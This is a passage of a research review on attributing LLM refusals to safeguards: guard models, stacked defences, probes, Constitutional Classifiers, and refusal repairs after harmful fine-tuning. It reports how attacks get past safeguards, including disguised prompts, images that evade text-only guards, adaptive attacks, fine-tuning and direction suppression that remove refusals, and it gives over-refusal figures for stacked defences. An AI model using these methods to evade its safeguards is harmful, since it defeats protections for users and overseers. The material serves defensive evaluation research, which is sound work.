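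Restoring the activation along this direction to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no tool call rather than a safer one.

Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) varied these factors in smaller steps on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Refusals fell and activations began to shift when tools were available, even without an explicit directive to use them. Refusals fell further when the prompt directed the model to act.

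*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gives more direct evidence about whether refusal in text carries over to tool calls. The study gave seven smaller open models harmful requests and a tool that could fetch a relevant web page. The models called the tool on 8% to 90% of requests, and 34% of those calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page did no harm by itself, but on average about three-quarters of the answers that followed a call were harmful.

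Nawal and colleagues also tested which part of a request influenced the call. They replaced the harmful topic or the requested action with something neutral, or removed details such as "step by step". Neutralising the action changed the call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for neutralising the topic and 7 for removing the detail. When they kept the page on the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models fetched it almost every time. Topic alone doesn't explain why these models sometimes didn't make the call, although the rewrites changed vocabulary as well as meaning.

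Compared with steering along a random direction, steering along each model's text-refusal direction lowered the rate of calls on harmful requests by 71, 33 and 6 points in three models and raised it by 12 points in a fourth. In the other three models, call rates left too little room to measure an effect.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 written refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary answers, none of which contained tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 points in three models that still made at least 95% of the harmless calls, to the nearest point. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so any fall in harmful calls could reflect that damage. Each result comes from a single training run.

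Refusal training on text can reduce harmful tool calls, but a developer can't assume that it will. Text benchmarks only provide evidence that a defence causes refusals in text. Before relying on it in an agent, the developer needs to compare harmful tool calls with and without the defence, and check that the agent still makes harmless ones.

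## Guard models and stacked defences: which part did the refusing

Suppose a developer runs 100 attacked prompts through a safety-tuned model with a guard in front of it. Alone, the guard would block 60 and the model would refuse 70. 50 prompts are in both groups, so the system refuses 60 + 70 − 50 = 80. The guard screens each prompt before the model receives it, so 60 refusals come from the guard and 20 from the model.

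There are at least three ways to divide the credit:

| Measure | Guard | Model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted share | 75% (60 of 80) | 25% (20 of 80) | Which component produced the refusals that users received? |
| Marginal contribution | 10 | 20 | How many refusals would the system lose without this component? |
| Shapley value | 35 | 45 | How can the whole total be split between the components? |

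The guard's marginal contribution is the effect defined at the start, counted in refusals. Without the guard, the model would still refuse 70, so the guard adds 10. This is the figure that matters to a developer considering switching the guard off.

The two marginal contributions add up to only 30, because neither includes the 50 prompts that both components would stop. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides those prompts too. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the components, here assuming that a system with neither would refuse nothing:

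```
guard added first:    60 − 0  = 60
guard added second:   80 − 70 = 10
Shapley value:        (60 + 10) / 2 = 35
```

The values add up to 80, which is useful for dividing credit or a budget, but removing any single component would not lose 35 refusals. Calculating Shapley values also requires results for every combination of components. Anthropic's breakdown of its first classifiers, described earlier, covered only four of the eight combinations of harmlessness training, prompt classifier and output classifier, so it isn't enough.

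The emitted share is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on which component acts first. If the guard checked the model's answers instead of the prompts, and would still stop the same 60 requests, the model would refuse its 70 first and the guard would stop only the other 10. The guard's share would drop from 75% to 12.5%, although the system would refuse the same prompts.

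The guard's share of refusals can also rise as its marginal contribution falls. If the model would have refused all 60 of the prompts that the guard blocks, the system would refuse 70 in total. The guard's share would then be 86% (60 of 70), but switching it off would not reduce the number of refusals.

### Separating guard blocks from model refusals

Zhang and colleagues measured the emitted share in systems where a guard's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. The model never runs on a blocked prompt, so each refusal has a single source. They counted an answer as a guard block if it exactly matched the fixed message, and used a model judge to find refusals among the rest. A looser match would have credited the guard with some of the model's own refusals. Researchers with saved answers from an old experiment can make the same split without running the model again.

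In the main experiment, WildGuard, a text-only guard model, screened prompts for InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open models that also accept images. Each condition had 100 harmful requests, which in some conditions were disguised as programming or logic exercises.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
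| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard and the models stayed the same throughout, but a detail that researchers don't usually report changed. Zhang and colleagues planned this analysis after collecting the data, which would normally weaken it, but they then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new sets of results.

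WildGuard's zero in the image condition doesn't mean that it is bad at recognising harm, because the software removes the image before calling a text guard. In a separate test, the researchers presented 100 undisguised harmful requests first as text and then as pictures of that text. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text, and Llama Guard 3, another text guard, blocked 81, but neither blocked any as pictures. Neither guard blocked any of 200 harmless requests presented as pictures either, so their output was the same for all 300 images. A developer who tested only harmless images could easily conclude that the guards separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

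GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form. It also blocked 81 of 100 harmless image requests chosen to look alarming, and 11 of 100 ordinary ones. Adding the missing image coverage therefore worked, but the guard over-refused many borderline requests.

### Large shares with small effects

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without a guard. The table shows some of the guards' shares alongside the change in attack success. Each row is based on 100 requests.

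| Model and guard | Form of the request | Guard's share | Attack success, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 | Plain text | 84% | 5% → 5% |
| InternVL3, WildGuard | Plain text | 100% | 5% → 0% |
| Pixtral, Llama Guard 3 | Plain text | 89% | 45% → 9% |
| Pixtral, WildGuard | Plain text | 100% | 45% → 0% |
| InternVL3, WildGuard | Disguised as code | 45% | 57% → 48% |
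| Pixtral, WildGuard | Disguised as logic | 41% | 51% → 31% |

Llama Guard 3 produced 84% of the refusals when placed in front of InternVL3, but attack success did not change. InternVL3 alone gave harmful answers to only 5 of the plain requests, so almost all the requests the guard blocked would have received safe responses anyway. Pixtral alone gave harmful answers to far more of them, and with the guard in front of it, attack success fell by 36 points, though the guard's share of refusals was similar. On the disguised requests, WildGuard produced 41% of the refusals and attack success fell by 20 points, four times the largest drop possible on InternVL3's plain requests.

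The researchers say that the share measures how much each part of a system contributes to its refusals, not how much harm the system prevents. A system whose guard has a share of zero may still be safe because the model itself refuses. The share is most useful for checking where refusals come from before crediting them all to the guard.

In about 5% of 5,000 answers, the model refused and then partly complied, so between them the two judges counted these answers as both refusals and successful attacks.

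### An evaluation that gave defences the original request

WildGuard's 99% share could not occur in deployment, where a guard receives only what the attacker sends. Benchmarks often store the original harmful request alongside the disguised version, and evaluation software can pass the original to the guard by mistake. Given the original, WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 points instead of 9 to 20, which made it look three to six times as effective.

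The largest discrepancy involved ECSO, a defence for models that read images. It works in up to four steps:

```
1. The model answers the prompt.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful.
3. If so, the model describes the image in words.
4. The model answers again, using the description instead of the image.
```

Steps 2 to 4 each include a copy of the user's request, and the evaluator can use either the disguised version or the original. ECSO does nothing unless the prompt includes an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to trigger it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with requests disguised as code, attack success fell by 63 points (from 68% to 5%) when ECSO received the originals. When it received the disguised versions, attack success fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

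The researchers had collected the two results on different days, and a hosted model can change between tests. They repeated four of these comparisons, collecting the results for both versions together. The 3-point fall became an 11-point fall, still not significant, and the gap between the two versions was 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 originally. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, but the gap remained large.

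The obvious explanation is that the original request helped the model recognise harm in step 2, and Zhang and colleagues had registered this as their prediction. To test it, they gave the original to one step at a time on InternVL3 and Pixtral. Giving it to step 2 moved attack success by no more than 4 points in any comparison. Giving it to step 4 cut attack success on the code-disguised requests by 18 points in one model and 26 in the other, which was half of the full effect in InternVL3 and slightly more than all of it in Pixtral. (A part can exceed the whole here because the results came from separate runs.)

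So the prediction was wrong, at least for the code disguise. In the last step, the model was answering a plain harmful request instead of the attack, and plain requests are easier to refuse. ECSO hadn't become better at detecting attacks. This explanation is less certain for the logic-disguised requests, because no single step had a significant effect on them.

The extra information made little difference to SemanticSmooth, which answers several paraphrases of a prompt and picks one answer by vote. On InternVL3, it cut attack success on code-disguised requests from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version it received. SemanticSmooth uses the original request only to choose between answers the model has already written, so the original can't replace the attack. The researchers also examined four other sets of evaluation software and a popular benchmark. They found data layouts that would make the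 same mistake easy, but no published result inflated by it.

### Whether different layers miss the same attacks

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how far their failures overlap. In the opening example, the guard misses 40% of the prompts and the model misses 30%. If their failures were independent, 40% × 30% = 12% of the attacks would get past both, but 20% do. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two safeguards tested on the same prompts:

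```
success against both = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which attacks get past each safeguard alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.36.

The difficulty is in measuring *ρ*. Researchers often attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests get through, but an attacker will use different wording against each safeguard. The results then don't describe what happens when both receive the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three quantities:

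| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both, in any wording |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Whether they miss the same prompts, as the formula requires |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the whole stack | How often an attacker succeeds against the deployed system |

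They measured all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: a guard model, two probes, a filter for improbable text, a test for unusual tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes the majority vote. An automated search looked for a successful wording of each of 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs against each safeguard.

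When the safeguards were attacked separately, the results for pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations are not good evidence of shared blind spots, because two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind it differed from one another by up to 0.094.

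Most of the correlation seems to arise because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards still aren't independent, but this experiment gives no good evidence that any two of them share a weakness specific to that pair.

Giving every safeguard the same prompts was misleading in a different way. Across 800 attacked prompts, the failures of the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000 because neither had blocked anything and both returned Vicuna's answer. The researchers noticed this because they had also run the unguarded model on the same prompts, which they recommend as a standard control.

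A safeguard can block many prompts while barely changing which attacks succeed. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that refuses more readily than Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Most of those attacks would have failed anyway, so almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it (correlation 0.965). The unusual-token test blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation with the unguarded model was 0.520, so it evidently stopped many more attacks that would have worked.

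### What each safeguard adds

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Vicuna with a second attack, in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against each safeguard, and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard added to Vicuna | First attack | Second attack | Harmless requests refused |
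|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Majority-vote aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token test | 74% | 24% | 8% |

Under the first attack, five of the seven safeguards had no effect distinguishable from chance in the study. The aggregator helped a little, and only the guard model made a large difference. A developer with these results might reasonably keep the guard model and drop everything else.

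The second attack got past the guard more often than the first, but the comparison with the unguarded model matters more for attribution. Without the guard, the second attack succeeded only 22% of the time, so the guard lowered its success rate by about 3 percentage points, compared with 71 for the first attack. The refusal-encouraging prompt had no effect on the first attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%.

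These differences may understate what the safeguards contribute, because each attack on a defended model started with prompts found by attacking the unguarded model, then searched further. But the change in ranking is too large to dismiss, so developers shouldn't choose which safeguards to keep based on marginal contributions measured under one attack.

The middle-layer probe mentioned earlier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93) but blocked no attacked prompts. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but this lowered attack success only from 7% to 3%, because Vicuna gave few harmful answers to them even without the probe. The researchers had set the probe's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

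### What the whole stack adds

With all seven safeguards in place, the first attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over-refusal rose from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack. The other six safeguards therefore added 57 points of over-refusal without a clear gain against this attack, though some of them might have helped against the second.

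Testing the safeguards one at a time would have underestimated how often the full stack refuses harmless requests. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, so a developer who combined those results would expect 60% over-refusal. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a set of 400 harmless but alarming requests, it refused 398.

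Two of the safeguards change what the model receives instead of deciding whether to block it. The refusal-encouraging prompt alters the instructions, and the aggregator alters the request. Vicuna may answer a request after either change alone but refuse it after both, which would explain refusals that no single safeguard produced. The opening example, in which a guard and a model overlap on 50 prompts, wouldn't describe a system like this, because the components affect one another's decisions.

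Combining results from separate attacks also underestimated attack success. Without the guard model, the same 47% of requests got past each of the remaining six safeguards when they were attacked separately, but 57% got past all six when they were attacked together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards.

Chance in the attack could explain much of the gap instead. Two separate runs against the *unguarded* model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests:

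```
0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67
```

The two probes gave almost exactly this result. Both separate attacks succeeded on 67% of requests, and an attack on the two probes together succeeded on 75%. Neither probe had blocked any of the attacked prompts, so the probes probably had no effects that could interact. Requiring six separate runs to succeed would lower the estimate further. The 23 extra refusals of harmless requests are much better evidence of interaction, because those requests involved no search for successful wordings.

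Under either explanation, a developer who wants to know how often attacks succeed against a stack, or how often it refuses harmless requests, has to test the assembled stack.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the unguarded model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful test of these ideas on a commercial system because Sharma and colleagues compared Claude with and without them. The effect varied greatly with the prompts. In the two tests described earlier, adding both classifiers cut attack success from 14% to 0.5% on the red-team sample and from 86% to less than 5% on the chemical weapons prompts.

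The second test left much more room for a large effect because its attack set excluded prompts that had failed to get harmful answers from a helpful-only model. The classifiers could cut attack success by at most 14 points on the red-team sample and 86 on the chemical-weapons set. The two tests also used different versions of the classifiers, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

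Human red teaming was a harder test than the before-and-after tests. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all of ten target questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Because the study didn't run the same programme against Claude without classifiers, this result is good evidence about the guarded system as a whole, but the before-and-after tests are better evidence of what the classifiers contributed.

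Those red teamers also faced the prototype with the very high over-refusal rate. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and had lower attack success on the sampled queries, but those queries weren't designed to beat it. The version for chemical weapons slightly increased refusals and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An evaluation should report both increases alongside the fall in attack success, since a developer could avoid them by relying on the model's own refusals.

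Much of Anthropic's later work aimed to reduce these costs. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first was their own version of the older pair of classifiers. The second replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with its prompt. The third used a small classifier to decide which exchanges to send to a larger one, and the fourth used a linear probe for that first check.

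| Guard system | Compute, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses roughly one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Its improvement in over-refusal is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare its 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier work, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

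The final system's low vulnerability rate is based on one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries. At the older pair's rate, red teamers would have found 3.7 on average, but if finds were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but one find is too few to establish how much more robust the final system is. The researchers also changed the target questions and payments between some of the tests.

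Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, but the table contains no vulnerability rate for Claude without a guard. The table can therefore help a developer choose between guards, but it doesn't show how many serious vulnerabilities any of them prevented.

### Blended scores

The final system also can't be divided into refusals by the probe and refusals by the classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of production traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores before deciding whether to block:

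```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

A block may depend on both the probe's score and the classifier's, so the two components don't produce separate messages that can be counted. A developer can still measure how much each component adds to the other by comparing the combination with the probe alone and with the classifier alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, an external classifier and the two combined on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red teaming, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. The combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone, and fewer than two external classifiers combined. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. All the systems scored the same exchanges, which makes the comparison fairer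 than attacking each system separately. The results support the view that the probe adds information the other classifiers miss.

The researchers chose the best weights using the test exchanges, which tends to overstate how well the combinations perform. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so tuning probably explains little of their advantage. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so we can't tell from the stored exchanges whether the probe would contribute as much against someone trying to defeat both parts at once.

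## Whether the dependence survives new attacks and further training

A model's refusals of ordinary harmful requests can depend on a component that adds almost nothing against the attacks its developers built it to stop. Circuit breakers showed the reverse pattern in Llama-3-8B, helping far more when the attacker wrote the opening words of the answer than on direct requests.

Researchers often measure a component's effect with existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack against it. Customers and users of open models can also train a model further after its developer finishes testing it.

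### Attackers who know the defence

An old rule in computer security is to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule to Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle that designers should assume the adversary knows everything about a system except a small, easily replaced secret, such as an encryption key.

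Carlini and colleagues wrote about classifiers that attackers fool with specially designed inputs. Most defences proposed in that field quickly proved weaker than their developers believed. One reason was that researchers tested new defences with attacks that others had tuned against older ones. Such an attack can fail simply because it is poorly suited to the new defence.

The alternative is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as an attack built after the defence is final, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

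In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time with a defence in place, the defence can be lowering that attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, however well it did in earlier tests.

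Measuring a component's effect under adaptive attack takes two separate attacks:

```
adaptive effect =  lowest refusal rate an allowed attack reaches with the component
                 − lowest refusal rate an allowed attack reaches without it
```

The harmful requests, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's budget can be the same for every system, but the prompts must differ because an attacker will word the same request differently for each system.

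When researchers try several attacks, they should count a request as refused only if the model refuses it under every attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different 50 of 100 requests, an attacker who can use both gets all 100 answers.

### Protecting the layers where refusal comes back

Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen harmful examples can remove most of its refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests one natural defence, which is to find the layers where refusal can be restored and then protect them.

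The researchers fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on between 5 and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using three random seeds each time. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of AdvBench requests, down from at least 91%.

Patching in the original model's activations, one layer at a time, then restored the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has layers numbered 0 to 31, the refusal rate was at most 5% when layer 12 was patched, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and at least 90% at layer 18. The other five models had similarly sharp transitions, between 47% and 81% of the way through the network. The average depth of the transition was the same after 50 harmful examples as after 100.

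Activations from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% of refusals in Llama, but those from a different harmful prompt restored about half in the middle layers, so the patch seems to carry, in part, a general tendency to refuse.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply this result by freezing every layer up to the transition, so that customers' data can't change them. The researchers froze those layers and repeated the attack on the remaining ones. The table shows the results after 100 harmful examples. The guard model Llama Guard 3 classified which answers were unsafe.

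| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals, original model | Refusals after attack, with freeze | Unsafe answers after attack, without → with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% → 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% → 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% → 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% → 23–63% |
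| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% → 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% → 70–86% |

The freeze preserved almost no refusals in any of the six models, but it did reduce harm somewhat. Across all six, the share of answers that the guard model rated safe even though they contained no refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning, often after restating the request. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had much less effect on unsafe answers, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

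The two measures diverged even more in an extreme version of the test, where every layer but the last was frozen and the attacker could change only that one. Qwen2.5-14B then refused just 7% to 10% of requests, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. The freeze therefore worked very well at preventing harm even though it almost completely failed to preserve refusals.

### What the freeze says about the frozen layers

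After the freeze, patching had to reach layer 27 or 28 of Llama to restore refusal, up from layer 15. Some upward movement was inevitable because the frozen layers were identical in the original and damaged models, so patching them couldn't change anything. But the transition to refusal moved about ten layers beyond the frozen region, and when the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, it stayed at layer 15. In the other five models, it ended up two to nine layers above the frozen region.

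The patching result was correct about the damage from the first attack. That attack had also changed Llama's upper layers, but the model refused again once it received clean activations at layer 15, so those changes weren't enough to prevent refusal. When the attacker could train only the upper layers, training produced different changes there that did prevent refusal.

Intact lower layers are not sufficient for refusal once an attacker has adapted the layers above them. They may still be necessary, because the original model's refusals could depend on them entirely. A developer can therefore correctly identify the layers that compute refusal, protect them, and still fail to preserve refusal.

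An earlier defence froze a band of middle layers that its developers had identified as important for safety. The freezing study tested it on four models for which those developers had published a band. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, and in all four models the published band did not do clearly better than an equally wide band elsewhere. This result doesn't contradict the original tests, because they used ordinary instruction data or data containing hidden triggers and didn't cover this kind of training.

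### A few harmful examples in ordinary data

The freeze works much better when harmful examples enter the training data by accident. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples of an ordinary task, with harmful examples making up part of the data. The table gives the resulting refusal rates.

| Harmful share of the data | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
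|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals and reduced unsafe answers from 78–94% to 8–16%. The model also learned its task nearly as well as without the freeze. Its prediction error on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when nothing was frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network preserved almost no refusals, which is good evidence that these particular layers matter.

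Most of the protection was gone when harmful examples made up 15% of the data. An attacker who chooses the data can include more of them, so the freeze protects careless customers but doesn't stop malicious ones.

These tests don't establish whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters, because the total was always 100. The number seems more likely to matter. When all the data were harmful, the freeze held on Llama with 5 or 10 examples and had collapsed by 25, which fits the results from mixed data. If the number is what matters, a dataset of 10,000 examples with 5% harmful would contain 500 harmful ones and could easily overwhelm the freeze. The tests therefore don't show that 5% contamination is safe for datasets of every size.

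The range also varies between models. With 25 harmful examples and nothing else, the freeze kept refusals at 95% to 98% in OLMo-2-7B but at only 21% to 52% in Tulu. In Yi, with 10 examples, freezing either end of the network kept refusals at 80% or more, so the choice of layers can't explain any benefit there.

### Harm that the model still recognises

The freezing study tested whether a damaged model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which a developer might cite in the model's defence. It used probes trained on activations to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

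| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 0.834–0.846 |
| Probe on three base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Probe on the aligned versions of those models | 0.946–0.976 |

Most of the ability to separate the prompts was present before alignment. The base models beat word counts by at least 0.061, and alignment added another 0.026 to 0.043. The researchers gave each pair of models identical input tokens, so differences in the chat template can't explain the added gain.

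Word counts separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well here, even though both sets came from a single dataset. The researchers avoided the common pairing of AdvBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) because word counts alone separate those with an AUROC of 0.992.

After the attack with 100 harmful examples, the probes trained on the original models still scored between 0.750 and 0.995 on the damaged ones. The damaged models refused almost nothing, so these scores are not evidence that their safety training still worked.

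A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a deployed probe will be accurate, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while a deployed probe has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores so far that, at the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples raised average accuracy from 60% to 71% on new prompts for Llama. In that stricter test, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, and its lowest result was only slightly above the 0.813 achieved with word counts.

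### Five checks for a protected location

The researchers recommend five checks before anyone bases a defence on having located refusal in a model:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows how it works.
2. Report the range of attacks over which it holds.
3. Measure refusals of harmless requests too.
4. Compare it with a matched control.
5. Give the defender a way to notice that it has failed.

The layer freeze fails the first check at 100 examples and shows why the second check is useful. The evidence for the other checks comes from attempts to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. These attempts use the update, which is the difference between the weights before and after that fine-tuning.

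One repair, which removes the two largest components of the update, restored refusals to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random components never brought them above 26%. But how well the repair worked depended on how the attacker trained the model. On Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the standard attack, 74% when the attack trained more of the weights, and 35% when that training also lasted longer. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, and an attack designed to defeat it left refusals at 0%.

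Another repair, adding a refusal direction back into Qwen's activations, raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%, almost the original level. It also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless requests, whereas the original model refused none. Without the third check, this repair would have looked like the best of its kind in the study.

The matched control gives the most direct evidence about what deserves credit for a repair. It tests a method that estimates a "safety subspace" from the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, then projects the update onto it. The projection changes the update's direction, but it also shrinks the update to between 8% and 17% of its original size. Shrinking an update that much brings the model close to its original weights, whatever the update's direction. The control therefore shrank each part of the update by as much as the projection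 did, without changing its direction.

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals after safety projection | Refusals after equal shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, more weights trained | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, fewer weights trained | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| First adaptive attack | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Second adaptive attack | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Shrinking reproduced the whole repair against the two adaptive attacks, so the repair there can't be credited to the safety subspace. The projection did better than shrinking against the ordinary attacks, probably because of the choice of direction. Running the control on only the adaptive attacks would have made the method look useless, and running it on only the ordinary attacks would have made it look more generally useful than it is.

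Both adaptive attacks targeted the other repair, which removes the two largest components, so the projection's high scores in those rows don't show that it would resist an attack adapted to it.

For the fifth check, the researchers built a detector from 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama and set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of them. The repair that removes two components failed on 14 of the attacked models. The detector flagged only 3 of these, all from an attack built to evade the repair. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary attacks, so a provider relying on the detector would have missed every failure that required no special effort.

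### Pretraining ingredients that outlast a removal

Developers could also try to make refusals harder to remove by changing the pretraining data. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compared six equally sized versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with different safety ingredients in their pretraining data. For each version, the researchers estimated a refusal-related direction in the activations, suppressed it, and gave the model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

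| Pretraining data | Refusals of harmful prompts once the direction was suppressed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text that classifiers rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus tags that mark harmful text | Stayed high, with a small change |
| The same rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Fell less than with rewritten text alone |
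| Rewritten text, tags and refusals together | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The version that used only rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often before suppression but was among the easiest to disable. A developer who ranked the ingredients by refusal rates before suppression would have chosen it over versions that held up much better under suppression. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the refusals that survived suppression weren't blanket refusals.

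The researchers think that combining safety ingredients spreads safety cues across more of the network, so that no single direction carries them. They conclude that refusal-only training is easy to neutralise, but they didn't test a version whose only safety ingredient was refusals. The version that added refusals to rewritten text did better than the one without refusals.

Some refusals may have survived because the researchers removed the wrong direction. They subtracted each group's average from the harmful and harmless activations, then took the direction along which the remaining activations varied most. This subtraction removes the difference between the two averages, which is Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The procedure may therefore have found a direction closely tied to refusal in some versions but not in others. The much larger Qwen3-14B lost no refusals in the same test,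 which could be a sign of this problem.

The published name of the full-recipe version also suggests it had a later round of instruction tuning than the other five, which might account for part of its advantage. The ranking is a useful starting point for developers, but it was tested on only one small model family and 50 harmful prompts, with no random direction as a control. Repeating the test with directions estimated from the difference in averages would show whether the ranking holds.

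### Never load-bearing, or load-bearing within a range

When a defence fails under a new attack, the model's refusals may never have depended on the component. The earlier tests may have been too easy, or the model may have been refusing without it. Alternatively, the refusals may have depended on the component, but only under conditions that the new attack went beyond.

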